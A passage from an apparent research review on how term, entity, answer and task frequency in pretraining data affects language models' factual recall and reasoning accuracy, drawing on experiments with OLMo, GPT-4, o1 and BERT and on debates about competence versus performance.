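The same approach worked on exam-style science questions, where the researchers used a keyword search to find up to 1,000 relevant documents per question. Replacing these documents lowered the smaller model's accuracy on one set of questions from 89.8% to 48.3%, still well above the 25% baseline. Matching is imprecise here too. GPT-5 judged samples of the matched documents and found enough information to answer the question in 9.8% to 61.3% of them, depending on the test and the search method.

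The two retraining experiments are good evidence that relevant documents cause factual learning. Both used fairly small models, though, and Nadkarni and colleagues studied only the first few thousand steps of training.

### The same fact in two directions

Some relations are symmetric. If Diego Maradona has a sibling named Raul Maradona, then Raul has a sibling named Diego. The second statement follows from the first by a simple rule. Both state the same fact with the same two names, so they don't differ in difficulty, term frequency or co-occurrence count. He, He and colleagues (2025) found in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* that an OLMo 2 model accepted the statement with Diego first and rejected the one with Raul first.

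They tested four symmetric relations: spouses, siblings, twinned towns and places that share a border. For each pair they counted how often both names, including known variants, occur in the Dolma corpus. They then asked the model whether the statement was true, using up to 36 versions with different forms of the names, and counted the fact as recognised if the model agreed with any version. The table gives results for OLMo 2 32B on married couples in which one partner's name occurs at least 100,000 times.

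| Occurrences of the rarer name | Recognised with the common name first (%) | Recognised with the rarer name first (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1,000 | 70.9 | 45.0 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 76.8 | 58.9 |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 75.2 | 66.2 |

When both names occurred more than 100,000 times, the order made no significant difference (66.6% against 67.3%). Siblings and twinned towns followed a similar pattern, but the differences for shared borders were small and often not significant.

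A model that had stored a marriage and applied the rule of symmetry would accept the statement equally often with the names in either order. On this evidence, OLMo 2 32B does not reliably apply even that rule when one of the names is rare. He et al. suspect that famous people are more often the subject of a sentence and so tend to come first in training text. They counted how often each name occurs but not which name comes first when the two appear together, so this remains a conjecture.

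The test included only true statements, which is a weakness. A model that is more inclined to say "yes" when a sentence opens with a famous name would give the same results without knowing who married whom. The models differ in how readily they agree. Llama 3.1 8B accepted 87% to 95% of the questions about twinned towns, while the much larger OLMo 2 32B accepted 10% to 24%. Adding false pairs in both orders would distinguish knowledge from a tendency to agree.

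### Wikipedia popularity as a substitute for counts

Counting the documents that state a fact is difficult even in an open corpus, so *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen, Asai and colleagues, 2022) instead measures a subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views. Its test, PopQA, has about 14,000 questions covering 16 relations, such as a person's occupation or a film's director. The correlation between a subject's popularity and a correct answer was roughly 0.4 for the strongest GPT-3 model and 0.1 for GPT-Neo-1.3B. On the 4,000 least popular questions, GPT-3 answered only 19% correctly, barely better than much smaller models.

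Page views distinguish entities that are common in the training corpus from rare ones, but they barely reflect differences in frequency among the rare ones. Mozafari, Piryani and Jatowt (2026), in *Pretraining Exposure Explains Popularity Judgments in Large Language Models*, indexed the 7.4 trillion tokens used to train OLMo 3 and counted the mentions of 2,000 people, places, organisations, artworks and products. The rank correlation between these counts and page views was 0.755 on average. However, the sample included only the rarest and most frequent entities of each type, which makes a high overall correlation easier to obtain. The correlation was 0.41 among the frequent entities and 0.10 among the rare ones.

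Other Wikipedia-related measures can be worse proxies for training-data frequency. He and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.255 between an entity's mentions in Dolma and the number of facts recorded about it in Wikidata, the database associated with Wikipedia. Noise of this kind usually weakens a correlation, so research that relies on Wikipedia probably understates how much frequency matters among rare entities.

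Counts from a different corpus may be a better substitute. Kandpal and colleagues counted the relevant documents for TriviaQA questions in five corpora and found rank correlations of 0.87 to 0.97 between the corpora. But most of those questions have between 100 and 100,000 relevant documents, so the agreement may not extend to very rare facts. The model's own judgments of popularity are another possible substitute. Mozafari and colleagues had OLMo 3.1 32B pick the more popular of two entities, and the resulting ranking tracked the corpus counts slightly better than page views did (0.795). They did not test whether the counts predict factual accuracy.

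### Stored facts that newer models fail to recall

Kandpal and colleagues estimated from the trend across BLOOM models that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match human accuracy on questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents. Research on newer models explains failures on rare facts differently. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and distinguished facts a model has stored from facts it can recall when asked.

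In this study, a fact counts as encoded if the model can supply it when given the original article up to the point where the answer appears. The model can either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, and more than half of its gradable responses must be right. To count as knowing the fact, it must pass the same threshold on four separate questions without the article. Two ask for the answer directly and two are reversed. For example, if a direct question asks where a band first played, the reversed one asks which band first played there.

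GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without reasoning first. The share of facts encoded differed by only a few percentage points between popular and rare facts, but the share recalled often differed by more than 25. When the models could write out intermediate reasoning, they recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but could not recall directly.

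Frequency still matters in these models, but apparently more for recalling a fact than for storing it. Some of the difference comes from the definitions, because a fact counts as encoded if the model succeeds on either of two prompts, but as known only if it succeeds on all four questions. Calderon and colleagues measured popularity by page visits. Their facts also come from Wikipedia, which developers are likely to include in their training data, so the results may not hold for facts that appear only once or twice on an obscure website.

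Their reversed questions also help in interpreting the test of symmetric relations. Models found the reversed questions harder than the original ones, but not when the correct answer was one of several choices. A tendency to say "yes" gives no advantage on multiple-choice questions, so this result makes it more plausible that such a tendency contributed to the asymmetry for spouses and siblings, although the models and facts were different.

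### Factual questions a model can answer by inference

Recall is the expected mechanism only if the model has no other way to find the answer. Calderon and colleagues did not allow intermediate reasoning in their encoding test because a model could use it to work out a fact it had never stored. They separately categorized facts that a model had not encoded but could produce after reasoning. These were less common, and they attribute them to inference from other facts, educated guesses or failures of the encoding test. Some questions require inference by design, such as those that chain two facts together.

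Models can also infer some answers without writing out their reasoning. Mallen and colleagues found that models could often guess people's nationalities from their names, and that when a question had few possible answers, models tended to give the most common one, such as "red" for a colour. Accuracy was high on questions about which country something is in and did not vary with the subject's popularity, but it rose steadily with popularity on questions about a film's director, where the title rarely gives a clue.

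A correct answer about someone's nationality is therefore as ambiguous as a correct product, since the model may have recalled the fact or guessed it from the name. Questions where the name suggests the wrong country can distinguish recall from guessing. For example, one of the facts Nadkarni and colleagues used is that Marc Lavoie is a citizen of Canada, but a model that guesses from his name could easily answer "France".

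## Reasoning accuracy and the frequency of entities, answers and tasks

In a reasoning question, the entities (names, words or numbers), the correct output and the task can each be common or rare. Suppose a model has to join the second letters of seven words to spell a new word. The seven words may be common or rare, and so may the word they spell. The task is rare, because people normally form acronyms from first letters. The arithmetic experiments mainly varied the frequency of the operands, a kind of entity frequency, within a fixed task.

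The prediction that all three affect accuracy comes from McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, who tested models such as GPT-4 on tasks like this one. A language model looks for a likely output given the input, and by Bayes' rule

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is how likely the text is in general, and P(input | output) is how well it fits the question. If a coded message has exactly one correct decoding, P(input | output) should be 0 for every other output, so it shouldn't matter how likely the correct one is in general. But a network's estimates are imperfect and rarely exactly zero, so some wrong answers remain possible, and those with a higher P(output) have a greater advantage. McCoy and colleagues expect this problem to be worse for rare tasks, because the model has had less chance to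 learn which outputs fit. They expect the frequency of the input to matter less often, since networks usually handle new inputs well when they resemble old ones.

### Entity frequency in comparisons

Comparisons such as France against Brazil can separate entity frequency from knowledge of the answer. At each checkpoint, Chan and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to predict which of two entities, *e*₁ or *e*₂, the model would choose. The probability of choosing *e*₁ is

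*p* = σ(*b* + *w*₁ log(count(*e*₁)/count(*e*₂)) + *w*₂ log(*v*(*e*₁)/*v*(*e*₂)))

where count is the number of mentions in the text the model has processed so far, *v* is the true value (here, the area), and σ converts any number into a probability. The constant *b* captures a preference for the entity that comes first or last in the prompt. The researchers asked about every pair in both orders, so a preference for a particular country cancels out and does not affect *b*.

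They measured the importance of frequency, position and true value by removing them from the regression one at a time and recording how many percentage points its accuracy in predicting the model's choices fell. This probably understates the importance of both frequency and true value, because the two are correlated and each can partly compensate for the other's removal.

The researchers first trained their own 163-million-parameter models on about a billion tokens. Models this small do not learn to compare countries by area from ordinary text, so the researchers added sentences that name two countries and state which is larger. These sentences made up 0%, 0.01%, 0.1% or 1% of the training data.

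In all four conditions, the models first chose the country they had seen more often. This tendency peaked at step 200 and had faded by step 1,000. With 0% or 0.01% task data, the models then chose by position and never learned the comparison. With 0.1%, they chose by position for a shorter period, and the true areas began to predict their choices around step 2,500. With 1%, the models skipped the position phase, and the true areas began to predict their choices within the first 1,000 steps.

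The added sentences covered every pair of countries, so the models might have memorised the comparisons. Chan and colleagues therefore trained a model with 1% task data that left out a random fifth of the pairs, and tested it only on the omitted pairs. The true areas predicted its choices about as well as they did for pairs in the training data, so the model was probably not recalling individual comparisons. This does not establish that it compares two areas, because each country still appeared in many other comparisons, from which the model could have learned each country's approximate rank by area.

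In a second set of experiments, the researchers replaced the natural Zipfian distribution of country mentions with a nearly uniform one, separately for the ordinary text and for the added sentences. The most mentioned country appeared about 6,800 times as often as the least mentioned when both distributions were Zipfian, and 11 times as often when both were nearly uniform. With uniform ordinary text, the early frequency phase was much weaker, and it nearly disappeared when the added sentences were uniform too. Models trained with both uniform also learned the correct comparison earliest. Comparisons of countries' GDP gave the same pattern. For people's birth years, the distribution in the added sentences mattered more, perhaps because ordinary text mentions individual people much less often than countries.

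Because the researchers changed the counts and retrained the models, this is causal evidence that skewed frequencies produce the shortcut. They acknowledge one weakness, which is that evening out the counts also changed the subject matter of the training text. They had to select different passages, with less about United States politics, for example, and more about Madagascar.

The models trained on Zipfian data never entirely stopped using the shortcut. Even late in training, they were more accurate when the correct country was the more frequent of the two.

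OLMo 2 models trained only on natural text showed the same sequence, frequency first and then position. The table shows their accuracy on country areas at the first public checkpoint and at the end of the main stage of pretraining.

| Model | Accuracy at first checkpoint (%) | Accuracy at end (%) | Text processed before true area dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 59.8 | 60.9 | Never dominates |
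| OLMo 2 7B | 65.1 | 64.7 | Never dominates |
| OLMo 2 13B | 66.7 | 74.4 | About 1 trillion tokens |
| OLMo 2 32B | 56.4 | 84.5 | About 400 billion tokens |

Only the two larger models learned the comparison. The 7B model's accuracy was almost the same at the end as at the beginning, and it didn't depend on the countries' areas at either point. The 13B model's accuracy fell from 68.2% after 17 billion tokens to 53.7% after 26 billion. The model had probably stopped choosing the more frequently mentioned country, which is right more than half the time, and started choosing by position, which is right exactly half the time. Someone looking only at accuracy might conclude that the model had briefly learned some geography and then lost it.

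Chan and colleagues also gave OLMo 2 32B eight other comparisons, such as which of two films is more recent or which of two universities is wealthier. They asked all nine comparisons in both directions, for the larger and for the smaller. At the first checkpoint, frequency was the most important predictor in 15 of the 18 versions, including eight of the nine that asked for the smaller. The more frequent entity is usually the wrong answer when the question asks for the smaller, so early knowledge of the right answers would not produce this result.

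The researchers caution that the sequence of phases may not hold for other kinds of task. They altered the training data only for the 163-million-parameter models, so they have no causal evidence about the effect of frequency in the large models.

### Models that know the numbers but choose by popularity

A model that picks the wrong river as the longer of two may not know their lengths. To test for this, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, asked ten models with 1 billion to 32 billion parameters to compare pairs and also to give each number separately. The questions covered ten attributes, including river length, city population and building height. Ranking the pairs by the models' own numbers gave the correct order considerably more often than the models' direct answers did. The smallest models' direct answers were barely better than chance.

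To find out what determined the direct answers, the researchers considered four factors: whether the larger entity was the more popular one (by page views), whether it came first in the prompt, whether its name was associated with words like "longest", and whether the model's own numbers gave the right order. They then selected questions so that all sixteen combinations of these factors were equally common, which prevents one factor from taking credit for another. For each factor, they calculated a risk ratio:

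RR = P(correct | factor favours the right answer) / P(correct | factor favours the wrong answer)

A ratio of 1 means the factor makes no difference. The ratio for popularity was between about 1.1 and 1.25 across the models. At 1.2, a model that was right 50% of the time when the smaller entity was more famous would be right 60% of the time when the larger one was more famous. Word associations had a weaker effect (about 1.05 to 1.15). Order had the largest effect of the three shortcuts in every model. Its ratio was almost 2 in Qwen3-1.7B, which is consistent with the small OLMo 2 models' tendency to choose by position. The ratio for the models' own numbers rose to about 1.5 in the largest models.

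Popularity, itself only a rough substitute for corpus frequency, is therefore a consistent but fairly small influence on finished models.

Models with 32 billion parameters used the shortcuts more selectively than those with 7 or 8 billion. Lehmann and colleagues looked at questions where a model's numbers and the shortcuts pointed to different answers. The largest models tended to follow their numbers when these were accurate, consistent across prompts and far apart, and to use the shortcuts otherwise. The gap between the two numbers was on average 0.79 standard deviations larger when 32B models followed their numbers than when they followed the shortcuts. For 1B models, the difference was only 0.04. Better knowledge does not explain the larger models' advantage, because Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate numbers than some much larger models but still did worse on the comparisons.

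Chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering, made the models' direct answers agree more with their own numbers. The researchers tested this only on Qwen3 models, in the "thinking" mode their developer trained them for. Accuracy rose by 5 to 9 percentage points on average, and agreement rose by nearly as much. Agreement should be perfect if a model looks up two numbers and compares them, but it was still far from perfect. In a sample of the written reasoning, the model often appeared to choose an answer before it produced any numbers. Some responses also exceeded the 1,024-token limit before giving an answer.

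### Two-step questions whose first entity and answer never occur together

Frequent co-occurrence can also let a model skip a step of reasoning. To answer which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born, a model should recall that she was born in 1984 and then recall which country hosted that year. But it could also produce "United States" because that name often appears near Johansson's, or because phrases about a country often end with it.

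In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues (2024) built a test that blocks both shortcuts. They searched about 4.8 billion documents from six public corpora and discarded every question whose first entity (such as Johansson) and answer occur in the same document. This left 7,232 questions. For each model, they also excluded the questions that the model still answered correctly with the first entity removed, as in "In the year the person was born, …".

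Latent composability is the share of two-step questions that a model answers correctly without writing down the intermediate fact, counting only those for which it answers both single-step questions correctly. A model is therefore not penalized when it doesn't know one of the facts. The table gives the results for the two best of 41 models.

| Model | All questions (%) | Intermediate fact is a country (%) | Intermediate fact is a year (%) |
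|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.4 | 82.6 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o | 7.6 | 84.5 | 5.7 |

The overall figures are low mainly because about 96% of the questions have a year as the intermediate answer. In other questions the intermediate answer is a country, as when a model is asked for the national anthem of the country where a certain university is located. Success on these country questions is good evidence that models can combine two facts they have never seen together. The models' training data is private, so the filter can't guarantee that the facts never appeared together in it, but the strong results persisted when Yang and colleagues used Google Search to exclude pairs that occur together anywhere on the web.

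The researchers could check every training sequence for an older OLMo model with seven billion parameters. They considered 110 questions where the model knew both facts at some point and was probably not guessing. It gave the right two-step answer at some point for 13 of them, and for 12 of those it had learned both single facts first. Even a fairly small model can therefore combine facts without having seen the answer alongside the first entity, though it seldom does.

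Tests that don't filter their questions give much higher scores. When the researchers used similar questions without the safeguards, latent composability was about three times higher. In an earlier collection of two-step questions about celebrities, they found that 85% had a subject and answer that occur together at least once in Dolma. Differences in fame may also explain some of the threefold difference. People whose names never appear near the answer are probably less famous, so a model may recall facts about them less reliably even if it can answer the single-step questions.

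The researchers suspect that questions are easier when the intermediate fact is a country rather than a year because training text more often presents facts about countries together. If so, training gave the models more examples of that type of two-step inference, which would be an effect of task frequency. Nobody appears to have checked this against corpus counts. When GPT-4o wrote out its reasoning, it answered 92.8% of the questions correctly, and the type of intermediate fact made much less difference.

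### Likely and unlikely outputs

Output frequency is hard to count directly, because most sentences occur once or never. McCoy and colleagues instead used an older model, GPT-2, to estimate how probable each correct answer was as a piece of text. They then compared high- and low-probability answers on the same task. One task was decoding messages in a shift cipher, which replaces every letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. With a shift of one, "How" becomes "Ipx".

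In the cipher test, GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence (such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?") and 13% when it was an unlikely one (such as "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?"). When it had to reverse a list of words, its accuracy was 97% for likely answers and 53% for unlikely ones. The difference was largest when it had to swap each article with the word before it, with 83% accuracy for likely answers and 2% for unlikely ones.

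Word frequency can't be the whole explanation. The test also included medium-probability sentences, and one of them, "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?", contains exactly the same words as the unlikely sentence above.

The errors also favored probable sentences. The researchers took ordinary sentences, replaced one word in each with a grammatical but improbable one, such as "chanted" in place of "changed", and encoded the results. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 decoded these messages to the ordinary sentence more often than to the altered one, which was the correct answer.

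Models also count words more accurately when the answer is a common number. Accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, so a list of 30 words could be easier to count than a list of 29. As in the arithmetic experiments, larger numbers are both rarer and harder to get right. But length alone would not explain the jumps, since longer lists should be harder to count. For four of the five models tested, accuracy also correlated more closely with the number's frequency than with its size. For GPT-4, the absolute correlations were 0.84 with frequency and 0.70 with size.

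The probability of the input mattered less, as the researchers had predicted, and had little or no effect on most tasks. The exception was giving a public figure's date of birth, where the model has to recall a fact about that person. This fits the evidence on factual recall.

### Common and rare versions of a task

The 25 possible shift ciphers all use the same procedure, but people use some more than others. McCoy and colleagues found that shifts of 1, 3 and 13 were the most common in the C4 corpus. A shift of 13 is over 100 times more common than a shift of 12. Julius Caesar is said to have used a shift of 3, and internet forums use 13 to hide spoilers.

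GPT-4 decoded at least half the messages with each of the three common shifts and fewer than 3% with every other shift. Difficulty doesn't explain this pattern, because a shift of 2, which GPT-4 almost always failed to decode, should be no harder than a shift of 3. Claude 3 handled some rare shifts well, which suggests a more general procedure, but it still did best with a shift of 13.

Pig Latin allows a finer comparison. Players of this children's language game move the consonants at the start of a word to the end and add *-ay*, so "frog" becomes "ogfray". Versions differ only in what they add to words that begin with a vowel. In the Pile, the researchers found 68 cases of *-way*, 46 of *-ay*, 26 of *-yay* and eight of *-hay*. They also tested *-say*, which did not occur. Four of the five models encoded sentences significantly better in some versions than in others, and accuracy broadly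 followed these counts, even though most words are the same in every version.

*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) provides another control for difficulty, an equivalent task that uses numbers in place of letters. GPT-4 was almost perfect on this task, so its failures on rare ciphers can't come from an inability to shift items along a sequence. Writing out the steps helped GPT-4 with the letters, but its accuracy still depended on how common the shift was, how likely the answer was, and whether it made errors in the steps.

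Common ciphers may be easy partly because the model has stored what familiar words look like in them. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks* (2025), GPT-4o was equally accurate on each of the first three characters of its output when the cipher shifted letters by 3 and the original text was English. With nonsense words or any other shift, its accuracy varied from one character to the next. A general procedure for a shift of 3 should work on nonsense too, so this suggests that the model recalled stored pairs of plain and coded words. However, the test did not compare the outputs with a training corpus.

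### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, released in preview in September 2024, produces a long hidden chain of thought before it answers. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards successful outputs rather than prediction of the next token in existing text. McCoy, Yao and colleagues repeated some of their tests on it in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024).

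Although o1 often outperformed the earlier models, especially at swapping articles, likely answers were still easier for it than unlikely ones on all four tasks. On the cipher with a shift of 13, its accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely.

The effect of task frequency largely disappeared in the first tests, where o1 did about equally well on common and rare versions of five tasks, such as sorting words into alphabetical or reverse alphabetical order. But o1 made so few errors that a gap would have been hard to detect, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When all the words to be sorted began with *i*, o1 was substantially better at alphabetical than at reverse order. When the coded messages had unlikely answers, it did better with the common shift of 13 than with the rarer shift of 12.

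The number of hidden tokens o1 used is another measure of difficulty. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used more tokens for the rarer cipher, but almost the same number for the common and rare versions of the other three tasks. As McCoy and colleagues point out, o1 was probably also trained extensively on next-token prediction, which may explain why it remains somewhat sensitive to frequency. The chain of thought is also generated text, so a bias toward likely wording could affect the reasoning as well as the final answer.

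No one seems to have published a repeat of these comparisons on a reasoning model from 2025 or 2026. Several related tests from 2025 measure whether a model can set aside a familiar rule for an unfamiliar one. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025), a 7B model trained with reinforcement learning answered 74.8% of ordinary problems correctly, and 41.2% of problems whose premises contradict what is normally true. A 3B model's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. The models might have relied on stored knowledge, but problems with strange premises could also be harder for other reasons.

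*MatheMagic* (2025) gets closer to the cause by examining wrong answers. Its problems change the rules of arithmetic and show the new rules through examples, and the researchers counted how often a model gave the answer that would be correct in ordinary arithmetic. Even the strongest models they tested did this, and weaker ones did it often despite seeing many examples. Confusion about the new rules would not by itself explain why models give the ordinary answer in particular. But that answer comes from the more common task and may also be the more common output, so the test does not separate the effect of task frequency from that of answer frequency.

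*Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) alters each problem by replacing either its entities with rarer ones or its format with a less common one. But it pools both kinds of altered problem into a single set for each task, so a lower score on that set could come from either change.

Tests of the strongest current models would need tasks hard enough to produce errors, as with o1. Token counts would be useful where accuracy is already near 100%, if the developer reports them.

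## Whether a learned rule should be indifferent to frequency

Researchers who take a frequency effect as evidence against abstraction rely on an argument that they seldom spell out:

1. A system that has a rule applies it equally well to all terms.
2. The model is less accurate on rare terms.
3. Therefore the model does not have the rule.

Razeghi and colleagues come close to stating the opening premise, here called the invariance premise. They write that if a model has learned to reason, its performance on less frequent terms "should not be significantly lower". *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models* (2023) gives a more general version, in which a competent speaker's performance depends on the properties relevant to the task and is invariant to all others. In multiplication, performance should therefore depend on the numbers' values and not on how often people write them.

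The argument is strongest when problems are sorted by how often an operand occurs near the answer. A system that multiplies 23 by 18 is given the operands and computes 414. Frequent exposure to 23 might help it read 23, but frequent exposure to 23 near 414 should help mainly if it stores the link between them. Sorting problems this way widened GPT-J's gap in all four arithmetic tasks when the prompt contained solved examples.

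The pattern does not hold for conversions between units of time. With sixteen examples, adding the answer to the count narrowed the gap in four of the seven conversions, including minutes to seconds (from 82.7 to 48.5 points) and hours to minutes (from 80.1 to 62.5). These tests are small, but each number appears in only one question, so adding the answer does not sort the questions more finely. Finer sorting may therefore explain part of the wider gap in arithmetic.

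### Rules with unreliable inputs

A system can apply a rule correctly to an input it has misread. Wei, Garrette and colleagues (2021), in *Frequency Effects on Syntactic Rule Learning in Transformers*, tested for this in BERT, an early Google model that fills in missing words. The rule was that a verb must be singular or plural to match its subject. They compared BERT with three hypothetical learners. An ideal rule-follower makes no mistakes, however rare the words. A lookup table stores only which subjects and verbs have occurred together. A rule-follower with noisy observations applies the rule but sometimes mistakes a rare singular verb for a plural one, or the reverse.

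The researchers trained BERT from scratch on Wikipedia so that they could count how often words occurred in its training text and alter that text. On grammatical but meaningless sentences, BERT chose the wrong verb form 15.6% of the time when the subject and verb had occurred together in training and 17.6% when they had not. A lookup table would be wrong half the time on the unseen pairs. The researchers then removed every sentence containing any of 60 chosen verbs and put some back, so that each form occurred between one and 10,000 times. BERT made steadily fewer errors on these verbs as the count rose, whereas an ideal rule-follower's error rate would not depend on the count.

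To find the cause of the errors, Wei and colleagues trained probes to read from BERT's internal activity whether it had classed each subject and verb as singular or plural. Like BERT, the verb probe made fewer errors on verbs that appeared more often in training, and the two probes' combined error rate was close to BERT's own. Most of the errors on rare verbs seem to come from misclassifying the verb rather than failing to apply the agreement rule. This is good evidence against the premise that a learned rule should be indifferent to frequency, since BERT generalised to new subject-verb pairs but was still worse on rare words.

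Another of their experiments fits the noisy rule less well. They kept the count of one verb form constant and made the competing form more common. BERT then chose the common form more often, even when it was wrong, although the probe recovered the correct classification as well as before. Wei and colleagues leave open whether BERT has the rule and a preference for common words overrides it, or it has no rule in such cases. Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on a current generative model.

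In larger models, the evidence that frequency affects how well a model represents its inputs is correlational. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, looked for relations that a model handles with one simple formula,

*o* ≈ *Ws* + *b*

where *s* is the model's internal representation of a subject, such as Miles Davis, and *o* is the representation from which it produces the object, such as "trumpet". The same *W* and *b* have to work for every musician. The researchers estimated them from eight examples per relation, then used the formula to edit the representation of Miles Davis so that the model would answer "guitar" instead. They call the share of edits that succeed the relation's causality score.

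Across about two dozen factual relations, causality scores correlated strongly with how often subjects and objects occurred together (0.82), and less strongly with the frequency of subjects (0.66) or objects (0.59) alone. Causality averaged above 0.9 once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred together an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo 7B, 2,000 times in GPT-J and 4,000 times in OLMo 1B. When in training a relation reached that level made no difference.

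These results weaken the strongest form of the argument a little. A model can use one mapping for a whole relation whose pairs co-occur often, so a high co-occurrence count alone does not show that the model stores each pair separately. But the relations are all factual, and even a model that uses one formula for every musician must have stored something about each of them. The counts are also averages over a relation, so they do not show that a model represents one rare term badly within a relation it otherwise knows well. A model also does not need the linear formula to answer correctly. OLMo 7B matched stars to constellations with 84% accuracy but a causality score of only 44%, although the pairs had occurred together only about 21 times on average.

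The objection is therefore sound in principle, and experiments on grammar support it. It has little support from arithmetic so far, because Kadlčík and colleagues found that recent models represent rare integers almost as precisely as common ones.

### The problem-size effect in people

People who know arithmetic are also slower and make more mistakes on larger problems, such as 9 × 8, than on smaller ones, such as 2 × 3. Psychologists call this the problem-size effect. *Cognitive and Neural Differences in Exact and Approximate Arithmetic* found the effect again in response times, both when people calculated exactly and when they estimated. Most adults know a rule for multiplication despite this effect, so unequal performance doesn't show that a rule is missing.

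The comparison with people helps language models less than it seems to, because part of the human effect may come from recall. *When Problem Size Matters* reports that people mostly retrieve the answers to sums of up to 10 from memory, and more often work out larger ones by counting or by breaking them into parts. *The neural bases of the multiplication problem-size effect across countries* describes a similar explanation for multiplication, in which pupils practise large problems less and neighbouring answers in the multiplication table interfere with recall, so that 8 × 6 may bring to mind 56. Ashcraft and Christy (1995), in *The Frequency of Arithmetic Facts in Elementary Texts*, found that school textbooks favour small problems and suggested that this partly explains the effect. If so, people do worse on 9 × 8 because they are recalling an answer they have practised less, rather than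 applying a rule unequally. Critics give the same explanation for GPT-J's errors.

Other psychologists attribute some of the effect to procedures. *Are small additions solved by direct retrieval from memory* argues that adults solve the very smallest sums by rapid, automatic counting. Response times rise with size when both operands are between 1 and 4, but not for sums from 7 to 10. A model in which people retrieve all small sums predicts a similar rise in both ranges. *Neural evidence for procedural automatization during cognitive development* likewise argues that children may learn to count faster instead of switching to memory. On this view, performance is unequal because people follow a procedure that takes more steps for larger numbers. The dispute remains open, which suggests that unequal performance alone cannot distinguish recall from rule-following in people, just as it cannot in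 models.

A person can take longer over a harder problem, such as 9 × 8, and still get it right. A language model does about the same amount of computation for each token, so unless it writes out its working, a harder problem can only make it less accurate. Some gap in accuracy between common and less common numbers is therefore more forgivable in a model. But this hardly excuses a gap of more than 70 points, since someone who could multiply, given a pencil and enough time, would not fail on most of the less common two-digit numbers.

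### Competence and performance

The pencil and the extra time matter because of Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence, the knowledge behind an ability, and performance, its use on a particular occasion. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates the difference with a student who passes a test by cheating and another who knows the material but fails from anxiety. It adds that researchers readily suspect language models of succeeding without competence but almost never consider that they might fail despite having it. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) similarly objects that evaluators may expect near-perfect accuracy from a model while disregarding people's mistakes. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) warns that a single success or failure does not settle whether a model has a capacity.

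*Deflating Deflationism* (2025) explains what this means for the argument from frequency. A failure shows that a capacity is missing only if no equally good explanation is compatible with having it. The argument is then a matter of degree, and Bayes' rule gives the degree:

new odds of a rule = old odds × P(gap | rule) / P(gap | no rule)

The gap is weak evidence against a rule if a model with a rule and noisy inputs would probably show it too, because the ratio is then close to 1. A gap much larger than noisy inputs could produce makes the ratio small and is strong evidence against a rule.

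But a claim of competence cannot be tested if its defender can blame every wrong answer on some interference. P(gap | rule) can then be as high as the defender likes, and the claim that the model has the rule no longer predicts anything. An explanation in terms of performance has to name the cause of the errors and predict something that a researcher can measure separately. The noisy rule did this for BERT, predicting that errors in agreement would not exceed errors in classifying the words. The prediction held for rare verbs but failed for verbs with a more common competitor.

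Another test is whether extra time helps. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) quotes the linguist Katzir's objection that people recover from many errors given longer to think, but that "further time and resources are of no use" to language models. That is no longer true in general. GPT-4o answered most two-step questions correctly once it could write out its reasoning, and more recent models use reasoning to recover many facts that they cannot recall directly. If written reasoning closed the gap between common and rare numbers, that would favour an explanation in terms of performance, which would be harder to defend if the gap persisted.

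*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* suggests that a model's competence, if it has any, lies in the probabilities it assigns to text, and that its answers to prompts are performance. Anyone who accepts this can't dismiss frequency effects as performance, because those effects also appear in the probabilities.

### Abstractions built from frequent instances

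Usage-based linguists would reject the invariance premise. They hold that speakers form abstractions from the specific phrases they hear, so frequency should affect every level of language. Ambridge, Kidd and colleagues (2015), in *The ubiquity of frequency effects in first language acquisition*, review evidence of such effects in children, from individual strings of words to abstract cues about who did what to whom. *Disentangling Effects of Input Frequency and Morphophonological Complexity on Children's Acquisition* notes that these findings fit most naturally with the view that children construct their knowledge of language from experience.

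This research distinguishes token frequency, which corresponds to term frequency, from type frequency, the number of different words that occur in a pattern. Type frequency matters most for abstraction. *Representation and Processing of L2 Compositional Multiword Sequences* found that second-language learners handled phrases better when many different words could fill the same pattern. For more proficient learners, this held even when the phrase itself was rare, which suggests that they were using the general pattern. The usage-based view predicts that a pattern seen with many different words will extend to new ones. The performance gap in arithmetic depends instead on the token frequency of individual numbers, so the view does not justify every frequency effect.

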